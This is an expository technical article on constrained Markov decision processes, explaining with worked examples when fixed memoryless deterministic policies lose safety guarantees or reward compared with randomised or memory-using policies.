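# When memoryless deterministic policies forfeit safety guarantees under constraints

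## What a policy may use, and what a safety guarantee promises

A memoryless deterministic policy is a rule that takes the same action every time the same state comes up. A thermostat that heats only when the room is below 19 degrees follows such a rule. Control engineers use these policies, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns to act from rewards by trial and error. For many problems with a single goal, no more elaborate policy can do better. But under a safety limit, such as a cap on average damage or a requirement that a robot keep returning to two different places, the best policy may have to choose actions at random or keep a record of the past, and in some problems every policy that meets the limit must do so. Whether this happens depends on what the policy may use and on the exact wording of the limit, so both need definitions.

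### States, runs and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$. Most versions add a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and a history is the part of a run up to the present decision.

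In full generality a policy is a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. Nothing in that definition limits how far back the policy can look, as Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, points out, though policies with infinite memory have little practical use. A memoryless deterministic policy, or fixed rule for short, gives up two separate things:

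- Memory. The choice depends on the current state alone, and neither the earlier history nor the clock affects it.
- Randomness. All the probability sits on one action.

A policy can lack one of these and keep the other. A memoryless randomised policy tosses the same biased coin on every visit to a state. A deterministic policy with memory might turn left on odd visits and right on even ones. (The literature on games says "strategy" for policy and "pure" for deterministic. "Stationary" usually means memoryless, and Gimbert, in *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, uses "positional" for a rule that is both pure and stationary.)

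Suppose a robot at a hub must keep visiting two stations, A and B, forever. Under a fixed rule, it always leaves the hub in the same direction, so it never visits one of the stations. With a single stored bit, it can alternate between them. Flipping a fair coin at the hub also works with probability one, and Randour uses a game with the same structure to show that randomness can replace memory. Randomness is not always enough, however. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) gives a five-state MDP in which every policy that lacks either memory or randomness does worse than one that has both.

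A finite-memory policy can be described as a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of memory values and a starting value. Its action function takes the stored value and the current state and returns an action. Its update function takes the stored value and the move just made and returns the new value. For the robot at the hub, the stored value is the station it visited last. The action function sends the robot to the other station, and the update function stores that station when the robot arrives. A machine with only one memory value is memoryless.

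If the action function returns a distribution, the policy randomises at each step. If the machine randomises only its starting memory value, the result is a mixed policy, which amounts to drawing one policy at random from a set and following it to the end. Pairing each state with a memory value gives a larger MDP, called the product model, on which a finite-memory policy becomes memoryless. Much of the theory relies on this conversion.

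### What the limit can say

A constrained MDP has one or more costs alongside the reward, with a limit on each. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing the limit. The differences between them are larger than they appear from the notation.

The most common version caps the expected total cost:

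$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory that raises output while keeping its expected maintenance bill under a ceiling $d$. Many algorithms start from this version of the constraint because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. But the limit applies only to the average over runs, so any single run may cost far more than $d$.

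A chance constraint limits the probability that a run is ever unsafe, $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t) \le \delta$. For example, a spacecraft might be allowed at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on landing. Engineers often replace this constraint with a limit on expected cost, where each unsafe step adds one unit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two are not equivalent. If a robot strays into a forbidden zone on 1% of its runs and stays there for 50 steps each time, its probability of ever being unsafe is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Without discounting, the expected count is never smaller than the probability, so keeping the count at or below $\delta$ also satisfies the chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues therefore classify the replacement as a conservative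 approximation.

A limit on discounted cost can err the other way, by understating the risk of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues say that assigning a cost of one on entering a failure state gives "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, which can be much lower than the true probability. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost. If all the crashes came that late, a 1% limit on the discounted cost would allow a true crash probability of more than 7%. Anyone certifying a policy from a discounted figure should check for this gap first.

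A chance constraint can also apply to a total, for example by limiting the probability that the discounted cost of a run exceeds a threshold. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies that case and lets the policy use information about the trajectory as well as the current state, because the limit depends on the whole trajectory. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), the optimal policy for staying in a safe set forever with a specified probability will generally have to randomise, and may also need information about the past.

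An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one. The simplest kind applies at every step. For example, exceeding a robot arm's maximum torque even once can ruin the hardware, so the torque must stay within the limit throughout every run.

A budget that no run may ever exceed is also an almost-sure constraint, but it applies to a running total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. How far the car can safely go depends on how much energy it has already used. The policy has to remember this if the state records only the car's position, but not if the state includes the battery level. *Saute RL* (2022) addresses this by adding the remaining budget to the state.

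*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a budget with an expected-cost limit on a small MDP. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right does neither. Under a budget of five units of damage that no run may exceed, the best policy goes left five times and then right. When the limit of five applies to the expected damage, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, so they are equally good under the expected-cost limit, but the second exceeds five units of damage on about a third of its runs, since $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a nearly identical example with a cap on return, where a coin-tossing policy and one whose return equals the cap on every run are both optimal.

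Some safety limits must hold after every history, not only at the start. For example, suppose a drone must keep its crash probability below 1%. Its policy is to fly on through storms, which occur on 1% of flights and bring a 60% chance of crashing. Other flights carry no risk. The crash probability is then 0.6% at take-off but 60% once the drone is in a storm, so the policy meets the limit if it applies only at take-off and violates it if it applies after every history. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) states the stricter version for an agent that cannot fully observe its surroundings. From every belief (a probability distribution over states) that the agent may reach before the end of its plan, the rest of the run must stay safe with at least a set probability. The paper uses the same threshold throughout and leaves open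 how it should change as the plan proceeds.

Omega-regular objectives are conditions on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. Four of them recur, and Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, define them by labelling the moves of the system:

| Objective | Condition on the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | a bad label never appears | the lift never moves with its doors open |
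| Reachability | a good label appears at least once | the parcel arrives |
| Repeated visits (Büchi) | a good label appears infinitely often | the patrol keeps returning to the gate |
| Parity | the largest number that appears infinitely often is even | alarms eventually stop, and service never does |

A run satisfies the parity condition if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, suppose each alarm is labelled 3, each completed service 2 and everything else 1. If alarms continue forever, the largest recurring number is 3, so the run fails. If alarms and service both eventually stop, it is 1, and the run also fails. The run succeeds only if alarms eventually stop and service continues, because the largest recurring number is then 2. With enough numbers and a suitable automaton, parity can express every omega-regular condition.

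### When a fixed rule loses nothing

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, one discounted reward and no limits, some fixed rule is optimal among all policies, including those with unlimited memory and any amount of randomness. Bertrand and colleagues prove it with an operator that takes a number $x(s)$ for each state and returns a new one. Up to a constant scaling, it is

$$(Ox)(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s') \Big].$$

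Applying $O$ to two different sets of numbers shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor $\gamma$, so $O$ leaves exactly one set of numbers, $x^*$, unchanged. A fixed rule that always takes, in each state, the same action attaining the maximum at $x^*$ earns exactly $x^*(s)$ from every state $s$. No policy can earn more, because applying $O$ to zero $k$ times gives the best possible reward over the first $k$ steps, and those values converge to $x^*$.

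Two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, with the same probabilities, and no later action can change the reward already collected. So an action that is best on one visit to a state is also best on the next, and the policy has no need for memory. Randomness doesn't help either, because choosing between actions at random earns a weighted average of what each would earn separately, which can't be more than the best action earns.

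The same holds for one parity objective. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) and *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) both report that in finite MDPs, fixed rules suffice both for meeting a parity condition with probability one and for maximising the probability of meeting it. No finite history can affect what happens infinitely often, so again only the current state matters. The fixed rule must still choose, among equally promising actions, ones that make progress, because a policy that only preserves its chance of success may wait forever. The result also depends on the MDP being finite, since with infinitely many states some parity objectives require infinite memory even to come close to the best probability. *A Survey of Stochastic Omega Regular Games* extends the finite result to parity games in which the controller, an opponent and chance take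 turns.

The robot at the hub is consistent with these results because no parity labelling of the hub and its two stations expresses "visit A and B forever", even though that objective is omega-regular. Adding the last station visited to the state makes such a labelling possible. By the theorem, there is then a fixed rule on the product model, which is a policy with one bit of memory on the original model.

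A limit can undermine either half of the intuitive argument that a policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Cost already incurred determines how much allowance is left, so the policy can no longer ignore it as a constant, and memory may help. If the limit is on an average, the best single action may break it while a weighted average of two actions meets it exactly, so choosing between the two at random may help.

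### Losing the guarantee, or only some reward

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* defines the feasible set separately for each class of policies, which makes clear the two ways a fixed rule can fall short. The feasible set for fixed rules may be empty even though some other policy meets every limit, in which case restricting the choice to fixed rules forfeits the safety guarantee. If the set is not empty, the guarantee still holds, but the restriction reduces performance when the best fixed rule in the set earns less than the best feasible policy overall.

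In Randour's example, the controller chooses once between two places and must reach each with probability at least one half. Every deterministic policy always reaches one place and never the other, so the set of deterministic policies that meet the requirement is empty, and extra reward or training time can't change that. Choosing by a fair coin flip meets the requirement.

Restricting an agent to deterministic policies can reduce its performance. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tests navigation with a cap on the probability of contact in a picking zone. No deterministic route on the map has a contact rate near 0.15, so at caps of 0.20 and 0.10 the best deterministic policy took a much safer and much longer route. Its expected cost was 29.35, about 15% more than the 25.49 for a learning algorithm that could shift between routes. The comparison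 somewhat favors the algorithm, since it met the cap only on average over time and could exceed it in individual instances. In the left-or-right MDP with a budget of five, the loss is total because the only feasible fixed rule goes right immediately and earns nothing.

Either loss can look like a disappointing training run, but the two call for different responses. A 15% longer route may be acceptable in exchange for a simpler controller. When the feasible set is empty, however, a designer can keep the fixed rule only by loosening the limit or changing the model, and whoever is responsible for the safety requirement should make that decision.

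People have good reasons to want fixed rules. In controller synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from a specification, Randour reports a consensus that simple policies make controllers easier to design and explain, and cheaper to produce and maintain. An engineer can predict what a fixed rule will do in a given state, and an auditor can check it state by state. Gimbert adds that several polynomial-time methods for solving MDPs rely on the existence of optimal fixed rules. But Randour doubts that a policy without memory or randomness is always simple, since a lookup table over millions of states can be harder to follow than a counter.

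Someone choosing a policy class can put these questions to a requirement, in this order:

1. Does the limit apply to an average over runs, to the share of runs that go wrong, or to every run?
2. Does the state already contain everything the limit depends on, such as energy used, places visited or time elapsed? If something is missing, either the policy has to store it or the modeller has to add it to the state.
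3. How many requirements must the policy meet at once? The baseline theorem covers one discounted reward or one parity objective, and no more.
4. Does the limit apply only from the start of the run, or afresh after every history?
5. Can the controller observe the true state, and does anyone choose moves against it?
6. If no fixed rule does as well as the best policy overall, does any fixed rule still meet every limit?

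## When limits on expected cost or probability call for a coin toss

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. Route a is always safe, but the robot delivers on time on only half of its trips. On route b, it delivers on time on 60% of trips and ends up somewhere unsafe on the other 40%. The operator wants as many on-time deliveries as possible, provided that at least 90% of trips are safe.

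If the robot takes route b with probability $p$, a trip ends unsafely with probability $0.4p$, so the limit allows $p$ up to 1/4. The share of on-time deliveries is $0.5(1-p) + 0.6p = 0.5 + 0.1p$, which grows with $p$, so the best choice is $p = 1/4$.

| Policy | On time | Unsafe | Within the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route a | 50% | 0% | yes |
| Always route b | 60% | 40% | no |
| Route b with probability 1/4 | 52.5% | 10% | yes |

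A robot with a fixed rule has to take route a every time, which gives up 2.5 percentage points of deliveries and no safety. If the operator tolerates an unsafe share of $\delta$, for any $\delta$ below 40%, the fixed rule loses $\delta/4$ of deliveries compared with the coin toss, so the loss shrinks as the limit gets stricter. It is a quarter of a percentage point when $\delta$ is 1%, and almost ten points when $\delta$ is just under 40%. At 40%, "always route b" becomes feasible, and a fixed rule loses nothing.

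### The linear program

With hundreds of states and several costs, nobody can find the right probabilities by inspection, but a linear program can. Its variables are the occupancy measure of the policy, meaning the expected discounted number of times that a run is in state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$x(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

The expected reward is then a weighted sum of these numbers, and so is each expected cost. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and let there be $M$ limits $d_1,\dots,d_M$ on costs $c_1,\dots,c_M$. The problem becomes

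$$\max_{x \ge 0} \ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

subject to one flow equation for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

and one inequality for every limit,

$$\sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,M.$$

The left side of the flow equation counts the times a run is in $s'$. The right side counts the ways of getting there, either by starting in $s'$ or by arriving from somewhere else. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, use the undiscounted version for problems where the agent must reach a goal, and compare it to a network: one unit of flow enters at the initial state, and all of it has to come out at the goals. To turn a solution back into a policy, divide the flow through each action by the total flow through its state:

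$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

Requiring this policy to be memoryless loses nothing when costs are discounted. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, recall the standard result that, for a fixed starting distribution, every policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and costs. So under limits on expected discounted cost, a memoryless policy that can randomize does as well as one that uses the past, and the only question is how much randomness it needs.

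In the left-or-right MDP of the previous section, going left leads back to the same choice, and going right ends the run. There is no discounting, so the flow equation is $x_L + x_R = 1 + x_L$, which gives $x_R = 1$ (every run ends by going right once). The reward is $x_L$ and the limit on damage is $x_L \le 5$, so the optimum is $x_L = 5$, and the policy goes left with probability $5/(5+1) = 5/6$.

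A limit on the probability of ever being unsafe fits the same program if the unsafe state ends the run, because a run can then enter that state at most once and the expected number of entries equals the probability of entering. If the run continues after the unsafe event, the modeller has to add a bit to the state to record whether the event has happened.

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use this idea to decide whether a controller can reach several targets, each with its own required probability, when the run stops at the first target it reaches. Without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, so they first remove every state from which no target is reachable. They then prove that three conditions are equivalent: some policy meets all the required probabilities, some memoryless policy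 (possibly randomised) meets them, and the linear program has a solution that meets them. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

### At most one extra action per limit

The same program bounds the amount of randomness. In the discounted case, if any policy is feasible, some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations. Adding a slack variable for the unused part of each limit's allowance turns that limit into an equation. If the policy can reach $n$ states, there are $n$ flow equations and $M$ limits, so at most $n + M$ variables are positive. (The flow equations of unreachable states reduce to $0 = 0$ and drop out.) Every reachable state needs at least one positive $x(s,a)$, because the policy must choose an action there. This uses $n$ of the positive variables and leaves at most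 $M$ for additional actions across all states.

An optimal memoryless policy therefore needs at most $M$ more actions than a fixed rule. In a model with 10,000 states and three limits, it can be deterministic in at least 9,997 states. Only a limit that the policy meets exactly can add an action, because a limit with room to spare has a positive slack variable, which takes up one of the $M$ places. If the optimal corner meets every limit with room to spare, it is a fixed rule, so requiring determinism does not worsen the result.

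Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved the bound for long-run averages in finite models and showed how a fixed schedule can replace the coin when there is a single limit. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved it for discounted rewards with a countable state space. They noted that a memoryless policy with very few random choices may still toss its coin infinitely often if the run keeps returning to the same state. So they also found optimal policies that randomise only up to some step and follow a fixed rule from then on. Such a policy needs at most $M$ extra actions for randomising and at most $M$ more for changing over time.

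The controller can instead toss the coin once, at the start, and then follow one fixed rule to the end. In a finite discounted model with $M$ limits, some mixed policy of this kind is optimal and uses at most $M + 1$ fixed rules, so two are enough for one limit.

Without discounting, randomizing once at the start is no longer interchangeable with randomizing at each step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a safe starting state and two actions. Action a stays there. Action b leaves, and leads to the target or to an unsafe state with equal probability. The run must stay safe forever with probability at least 0.9. The best policy leaves on exactly 20% of runs, so that 10% reach the target and 10% end unsafe. A memoryless policy can't do this. If it takes b with any positive probability at each step,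 it eventually leaves with probability one, and half of its runs end unsafe. A policy that randomizes once at the start can do it, by choosing "always a" with probability 0.8 and "always b" with probability 0.2.

In the left-or-right MDP, the reverse is true. Tossing a coin at every step earns five units of reward, but choosing randomly at the start between "always left" and "always right" fails, because "always left" does unlimited damage and even a small chance of choosing it breaks the limit on average damage. Anyone who applies a coin-tossing policy from the discounted theory to an undiscounted problem should check whether the problem needs a toss at every step or a single toss at the start.

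### Why a single limit costs reward and not safety

The delivery robot stayed safe under a fixed rule because it had only one limit to meet. In any finite MDP with one limit $d$ on an expected discounted cost, minimising that cost while ignoring the reward is an ordinary single-objective MDP, so some fixed rule achieves the lowest expected cost of any policy. If any policy meets the limit, that lowest cost is at most $d$, so this fixed rule meets it too.

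The argument also covers a single limit on the probability of ever being unsafe, since in a finite MDP some fixed rule minimises that probability too. The argument holds wherever the run starts, because one fixed rule minimises the cost from every state.

We can therefore test feasibility with little computation by solving the MDP for the cost alone and comparing the minimum with $d$. If the minimum is above $d$, no policy is feasible, even with memory or randomness. If it is at or below $d$, the fixed rule found by the test is feasible. That rule ignores the reward, though, so another feasible fixed rule may earn much more.

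Restricting policies to fixed rules can eliminate all of the reward. In the example of Wagner and colleagues, the only feasible fixed rule is perfectly safe, but it stays in the starting state forever and never reaches the target.

The one-limit result also follows from a more general argument. A randomised policy's expected cost is an average of the expected costs of deterministic policies, so if that average is at or below $d$, at least one of those deterministic policies is within the limit too. Randour reports more generally that, whenever expectations are finite, the payoffs a controller can achieve are exactly the weighted averages of the payoffs of deterministic policies, which may use memory. So one limit on an expected quantity never makes a coin toss necessary for feasibility, whatever the quantity is, but it may make memory necessary for quantities other than a discounted cost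 or the probability of being unsafe.

### Why two limits can leave no feasible fixed rule

The averaging argument fails for two limits, because the memoryless deterministic policy that meets the first may not meet the second. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two expected costs. Feinberg and Piunovskiy note that in a finite discounted model, the points of all policies together fill the convex hull of the memoryless deterministic policies' points, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. One limit allows only the points on one side of a straight line, and if any part of the hull is on that side, so is at least one corner, which is a memoryless deterministic policy. Two limits allow only a quadrant, which can contain part of the edge between two corners but neither corner.

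The simplest case is the two-target example from the previous section, which requires a probability of at least 1/2 for each target. Its fixed rules give the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and choosing between them with a coin can give any point on the line between them, depending on the coin's bias. Only the midpoint meets both requirements, so the coin must be exactly fair. If the designer lowers both requirements to 0.45, any probability of heads from 0.45 to 0.55 works, but fixed rules remain infeasible until one of the requirements drops to zero.

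Two limits don't always rule out a fixed rule. Etessami and colleagues describe a state with three actions and two targets. The actions reach the first and second target with these probabilities:

| Action | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the specification requires probabilities of at least 0.5 for both targets, the fixed rule "always $a_3$" meets it. If it requires at least 0.55 for the first and 0.25 for the second, no single action is good enough, but a fair coin toss between $a_1$ and $a_3$ gives exactly those probabilities. The second specification may well look easier, because it requires only slightly more for the first target and half as much for the second. The number of limits is only a sign that a coin toss may be needed, so the designer still has to compare the limits with what the fixed rules achieve.

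*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring problem in which the difficulty is dividing up time. An agent moves between a central state $R_0$ and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. It must go from the centre to one of the regions, where it can stay or return to the centre. In the long run, it has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre.

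An agent that starts in the centre and follows a fixed rule goes to the same region every time it leaves, so it spends no time in the other. Starting in one of the regions doesn't help, because if the agent ever leaves that region for the other one, its fixed choice in the centre prevents it from coming back. No fixed rule is therefore feasible. Tossing a fair coin in every state solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three states, and no policy could spend more than a third in the centre without breaking a limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also show that no fixed weighting of the time spent in the three states singles out this policy, which is a problem for some training methods.

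Every optimal memoryless policy for this problem also exceeds the bound on added actions. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent goes from the centre to $R_1$. For all three states to get equal time, the agent must leave $R_1$ with probability $q$ and $R_2$ with probability $1-q$. The agent must visit both regions, so $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and the policy randomises in all three states. The bound allows randomisation in only two, because there are two limits.

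Ross avoids such cases by assuming that every fixed rule leads to a single set of states that the run keeps revisiting. Here the rule "stay in whichever region you are in" violates that assumption because it creates two such sets. When a model doesn't satisfy the assumption, an optimal policy for long-run averages must in general both randomise and change its behaviour over time, according to *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*. The assumption is therefore worth checking before relying on the bound for a patrol or server that runs indefinitely.

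### Required performance is also a limit

A specification often sets a minimum level of performance as well as safety requirements. Mathematically, that minimum is also a limit, but people tend to count only the safety requirements.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator also requires at least 52% of deliveries to be on time. Route a is on time for only 50%, and route b still violates the safety limit, so no fixed rule is feasible. A robot that takes route b with probability $p$ meets the new requirement if $0.5 + 0.1p \ge 0.52$, which means $p \ge 0.2$, and it stays within the safety limit if $p \le 0.25$. Any probability from 0.2 to 0.25 therefore works. Before the new requirement, using a fixed rule meant only a modest loss of 2.5 percentage points in on-time deliveries. Now that the operator requires two of those points, no fixed rule can meet the specification.

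The same thing happens in any problem with one safety limit where a randomised policy can outperform the best feasible fixed rule. If the performance floor is no higher than what that fixed rule achieves, the rule remains feasible. If the floor is above that level but a randomised policy can still reach it within the safety limit, only randomised policies are feasible. If the floor is higher still, no policy is feasible. The floor should be checked early in a project, because whoever sets it may not know that someone else has already chosen a deterministic controller.

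A single sentence in a specification can also contain two limits. "Use route b on between 20% and 30% of trips" sets a lower and an upper bound, but a fixed rule can use route b only on 0% or 100% of trips. A requirement that an average exactly equal a target also sets two limits, as does a fairness clause that guarantees each of two customers a minimum share of the service.

If the designer must keep a fixed rule, they can look for a requirement to relax. In the delivery example, lowering the floor from 52% to 50% makes route a feasible again. Making route b feasible would require raising the safety limit from 10% to 40%, so the floor is clearly the requirement to discuss.

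### When noise in the state replaces the coin

Every model so far has had finitely many states. Suppose instead that the delivery robot starts at a random position along a one-metre dock, that every position is equally likely, and that the position has no effect on the trip. The rule "take route b if you are in the first 25 centimetres, and otherwise take route a" is memoryless and deterministic, because it always takes the same action in the same state. It sends the robot along route b on a quarter of its trips, so it matches the coin exactly, with 52.5% of deliveries on time and 10% of trips unsafe.

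Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that this works in general. They call an MDP atomless if no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action:

$$\mu(s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s' \mid s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s, s', a.$$

They show that for every policy in an atomless discounted MDP with bounded rewards, a fixed starting distribution and any finite number of criteria, there is a fixed rule with exactly the same expected total on every criterion. Restricting the choice to fixed rules therefore loses neither safety nor reward, however many such limits there are.

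Part of the proof uses gradual changes to a fixed rule. With finitely many states, changing a fixed rule means changing the action in a whole state, so the expected cost jumps. In an atomless model, the designer can change the action on a very small set of states and gradually enlarge that set, moving from one fixed rule to another without jumps in cost. With one criterion, the values that fixed rules can reach therefore form an interval. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend this to several criteria by induction on the number of criteria, which is the hard part of the proof. Their earlier results had already removed the need for a coin toss, but only by letting the rule change from one step to the next.

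Both halves of the condition matter. If the robot always started from the same spot, it would have no noise to use in choosing its route and would need a coin again. If only the start were random, the noise would help with the first choice but might be gone by the second. In the monitoring problem, a random start can also replace the coin. Suppose the agent starts in $R_1$ or $R_2$ with equal probability and always stays where it is. On average it spends half its time in each region, so this fixed rule meets both limits in expectation, even though it ignores one region completely on every run.

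In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider the condition mild in practice, since physical systems with continuous states usually have random disturbances. In their example, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. The noise spreads the next state over a continuum, so no single value has positive probability. If the same is true of the starting state, the theorem applies.

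Assuming that no single state has positive probability is reasonable for the position of a drone in the wind, but less so for many models that people build. A robot that returns to the same charging point after each job has a positive probability of being in that exact state. The same problem arises in a simulator that cuts off positions at a wall, because all the noise that would have carried the robot past the wall leaves it at the wall instead. Grid worlds and models with a handful of operating modes are not atomless either. A single terminal state is harmless, however, because Feinberg and Piunovskiy's more general theorem covers processes that stop and exempts the state in which they stop, since there is nothing left to decide there.

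A fixed rule may also have to use the noise in ways a designer would not want. The rule for the dock treats positions at 24 and 26 centimetres differently, although the difference doesn't matter to the trip. Someone reading its table of actions could predict what the robot will do from a given position but would find no reason for it. The rule also needs a sensor that can tell the positions apart. If the sensor distinguishes only ten equally likely positions, the robot can take route b on 20% or 30% of its trips, but not on 25%. The safety limit rules out 30%, so the best fixed rule delivers on time on 52% of trips, which is half a percentage point less than the coin and two points more than always taking route a.

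## When goals that unfold over time call for memory

As the first section showed, no fixed rule lets the robot at the hub keep visiting both stations, but one stored bit or a fair coin does. The coin's guarantee is slightly weaker because it could come up B forever, though such runs have probability zero.

The bigger difference is how long a station may wait for a visit. At any point, the probability that the next ten trips all go to B is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. But the robot never stops making trips, so at some point it will almost surely make ten trips in a row without visiting A, and at some point a hundred. On average, it completes its first run of ten trips to B after $2^{11} - 2 = 2046$ trips, or about a week at one trip every five minutes. Biasing the coin towards A makes long waits at A rarer and long waits at B more common.

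The goal "visit A and B again and again" allows such gaps because it sets no deadline. If the operator needs each station visited in any ten consecutive trips, the coin-tossing robot breaks the requirement with probability one, while the robot with one bit still meets it. Anyone replacing memory with a coin should therefore check whether the written goal is missing a deadline.

### How much memory each type of goal needs

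At the hub, a fixed rule can produce only two loops, and both fail, but a run that switches between them succeeds. Randour describes a theorem by Gimbert and Zielonka that gives a general test for when fixed rules are enough. It covers games in which two players take turns moving a token around a finite graph, with no chance involved. Fixed rules are enough for both players in all such games exactly when each player's preferences between runs have two properties. First, giving two runs the same beginning never reverses the preference between them. Second, interleaving pieces of two runs never produces a run better than both, a property that the goal of visiting two stations forever lacks.

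Most of what is known about memory comes from games like these, where a controller moves against an opponent and both see the whole state. Each state carries at most one label, or colour, and the goal depends on which colours recur forever. Besides parity, three forms of goal are common:

| Goal | The run succeeds if | Memory values a deterministic controller may need |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | the largest recurring number is even | 1 |
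| Rabin, $k$ pairs | for some pair, the good colour recurs and the bad one eventually stops | 1 |
| Streett, $k$ pairs | for every pair, if requests recur, so do responses | up to $k!$ |
| Muller, $n$ colours | the set of recurring colours is on a given list | depends on the list, at most $n!$ |

A controller with one memory value is memoryless, so fixed rules are enough in the first two rows. Chatterjee derived both results from a more general one, which also covers games where some moves are random. For Streett goals, *Dicing on the Streett* (Horn, 2007) restates the upper bound of $k!$ and proves a factorial lower bound. A server with three clients may need six memory values, and one with ten clients may need 3,628,800. These are worst cases over all games, so a particular server may need far fewer.

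A run satisfies a Rabin goal exactly when it fails the complementary Streett goal, yet the two kinds of goal have very different memory needs. This is because switching forever between two failing loops can satisfy a Streett goal but not a Rabin goal. If both loops fail a Rabin goal, then for each pair, either one of the loops contains the bad colour, which recurs as the controller keeps switching, or neither contains the good colour. With a Streett goal, one loop may neglect the first client and the other the second, so switching between them can serve both.

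The same check works for any goal defined by which colours recur. If two sets of colours each fail but their union succeeds, a deterministic controller needs memory in some game with that goal. If no two failing sets have a union that succeeds, fixed rules are enough in every such game.

### Reading a memory bound off the Zielonka tree

For a Muller goal, the exact worst-case number comes from a diagram called the Zielonka tree. Suppose a patrol robot has to visit A and B forever and, if faults recur forever, repairs must recur too. The colours are A, B, fault and repair. The top of the tree is the set of all four, which succeeds. Below a succeeding set come its largest failing subsets, and below a failing set come its largest succeeding subsets, until there are none left:

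- {A, B, fault, repair} succeeds
  - {B, fault, repair} fails, because A is missing
  - {A, fault, repair} fails, because B is missing
  - {A, B, fault} fails, because faults recur without repairs
    - {A, B} succeeds
      - {A} fails
      - {B} fails

The memory bound is computed from the bottom up. A set with nothing below it gets 1. A failing set gets the largest of the numbers directly below it, and a succeeding set gets their sum. So {A, B} gets $1+1=2$, {A, B, fault} gets 2, and the top set gets $1+1+2=4$. If the controller can win at all, four memory values are always enough for this goal.

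At a succeeding set, the controller has to keep the run from settling into any of the failing subsets below. It deals with them in rotation and needs separate memory values for each, so the total is the sum of their requirements. At a failing set, the controller can divide the game into regions, and the run eventually stays in one of them. Each region belongs to one of the succeeding subsets below, and the controller can reuse the same memory values in all regions, so it needs only the maximum of their requirements.

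In *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, Horn (2009) credits this count to Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz. They also proved that it is tight, meaning that for every Muller goal there is a game the controller can win with that many memory values but not with fewer. The check on unions follows from the count. The count is 1 exactly when no succeeding set in the tree has two failing sets directly below it. The union of two such failing sets always succeeds, because no larger failing subset of the set above contains either one.

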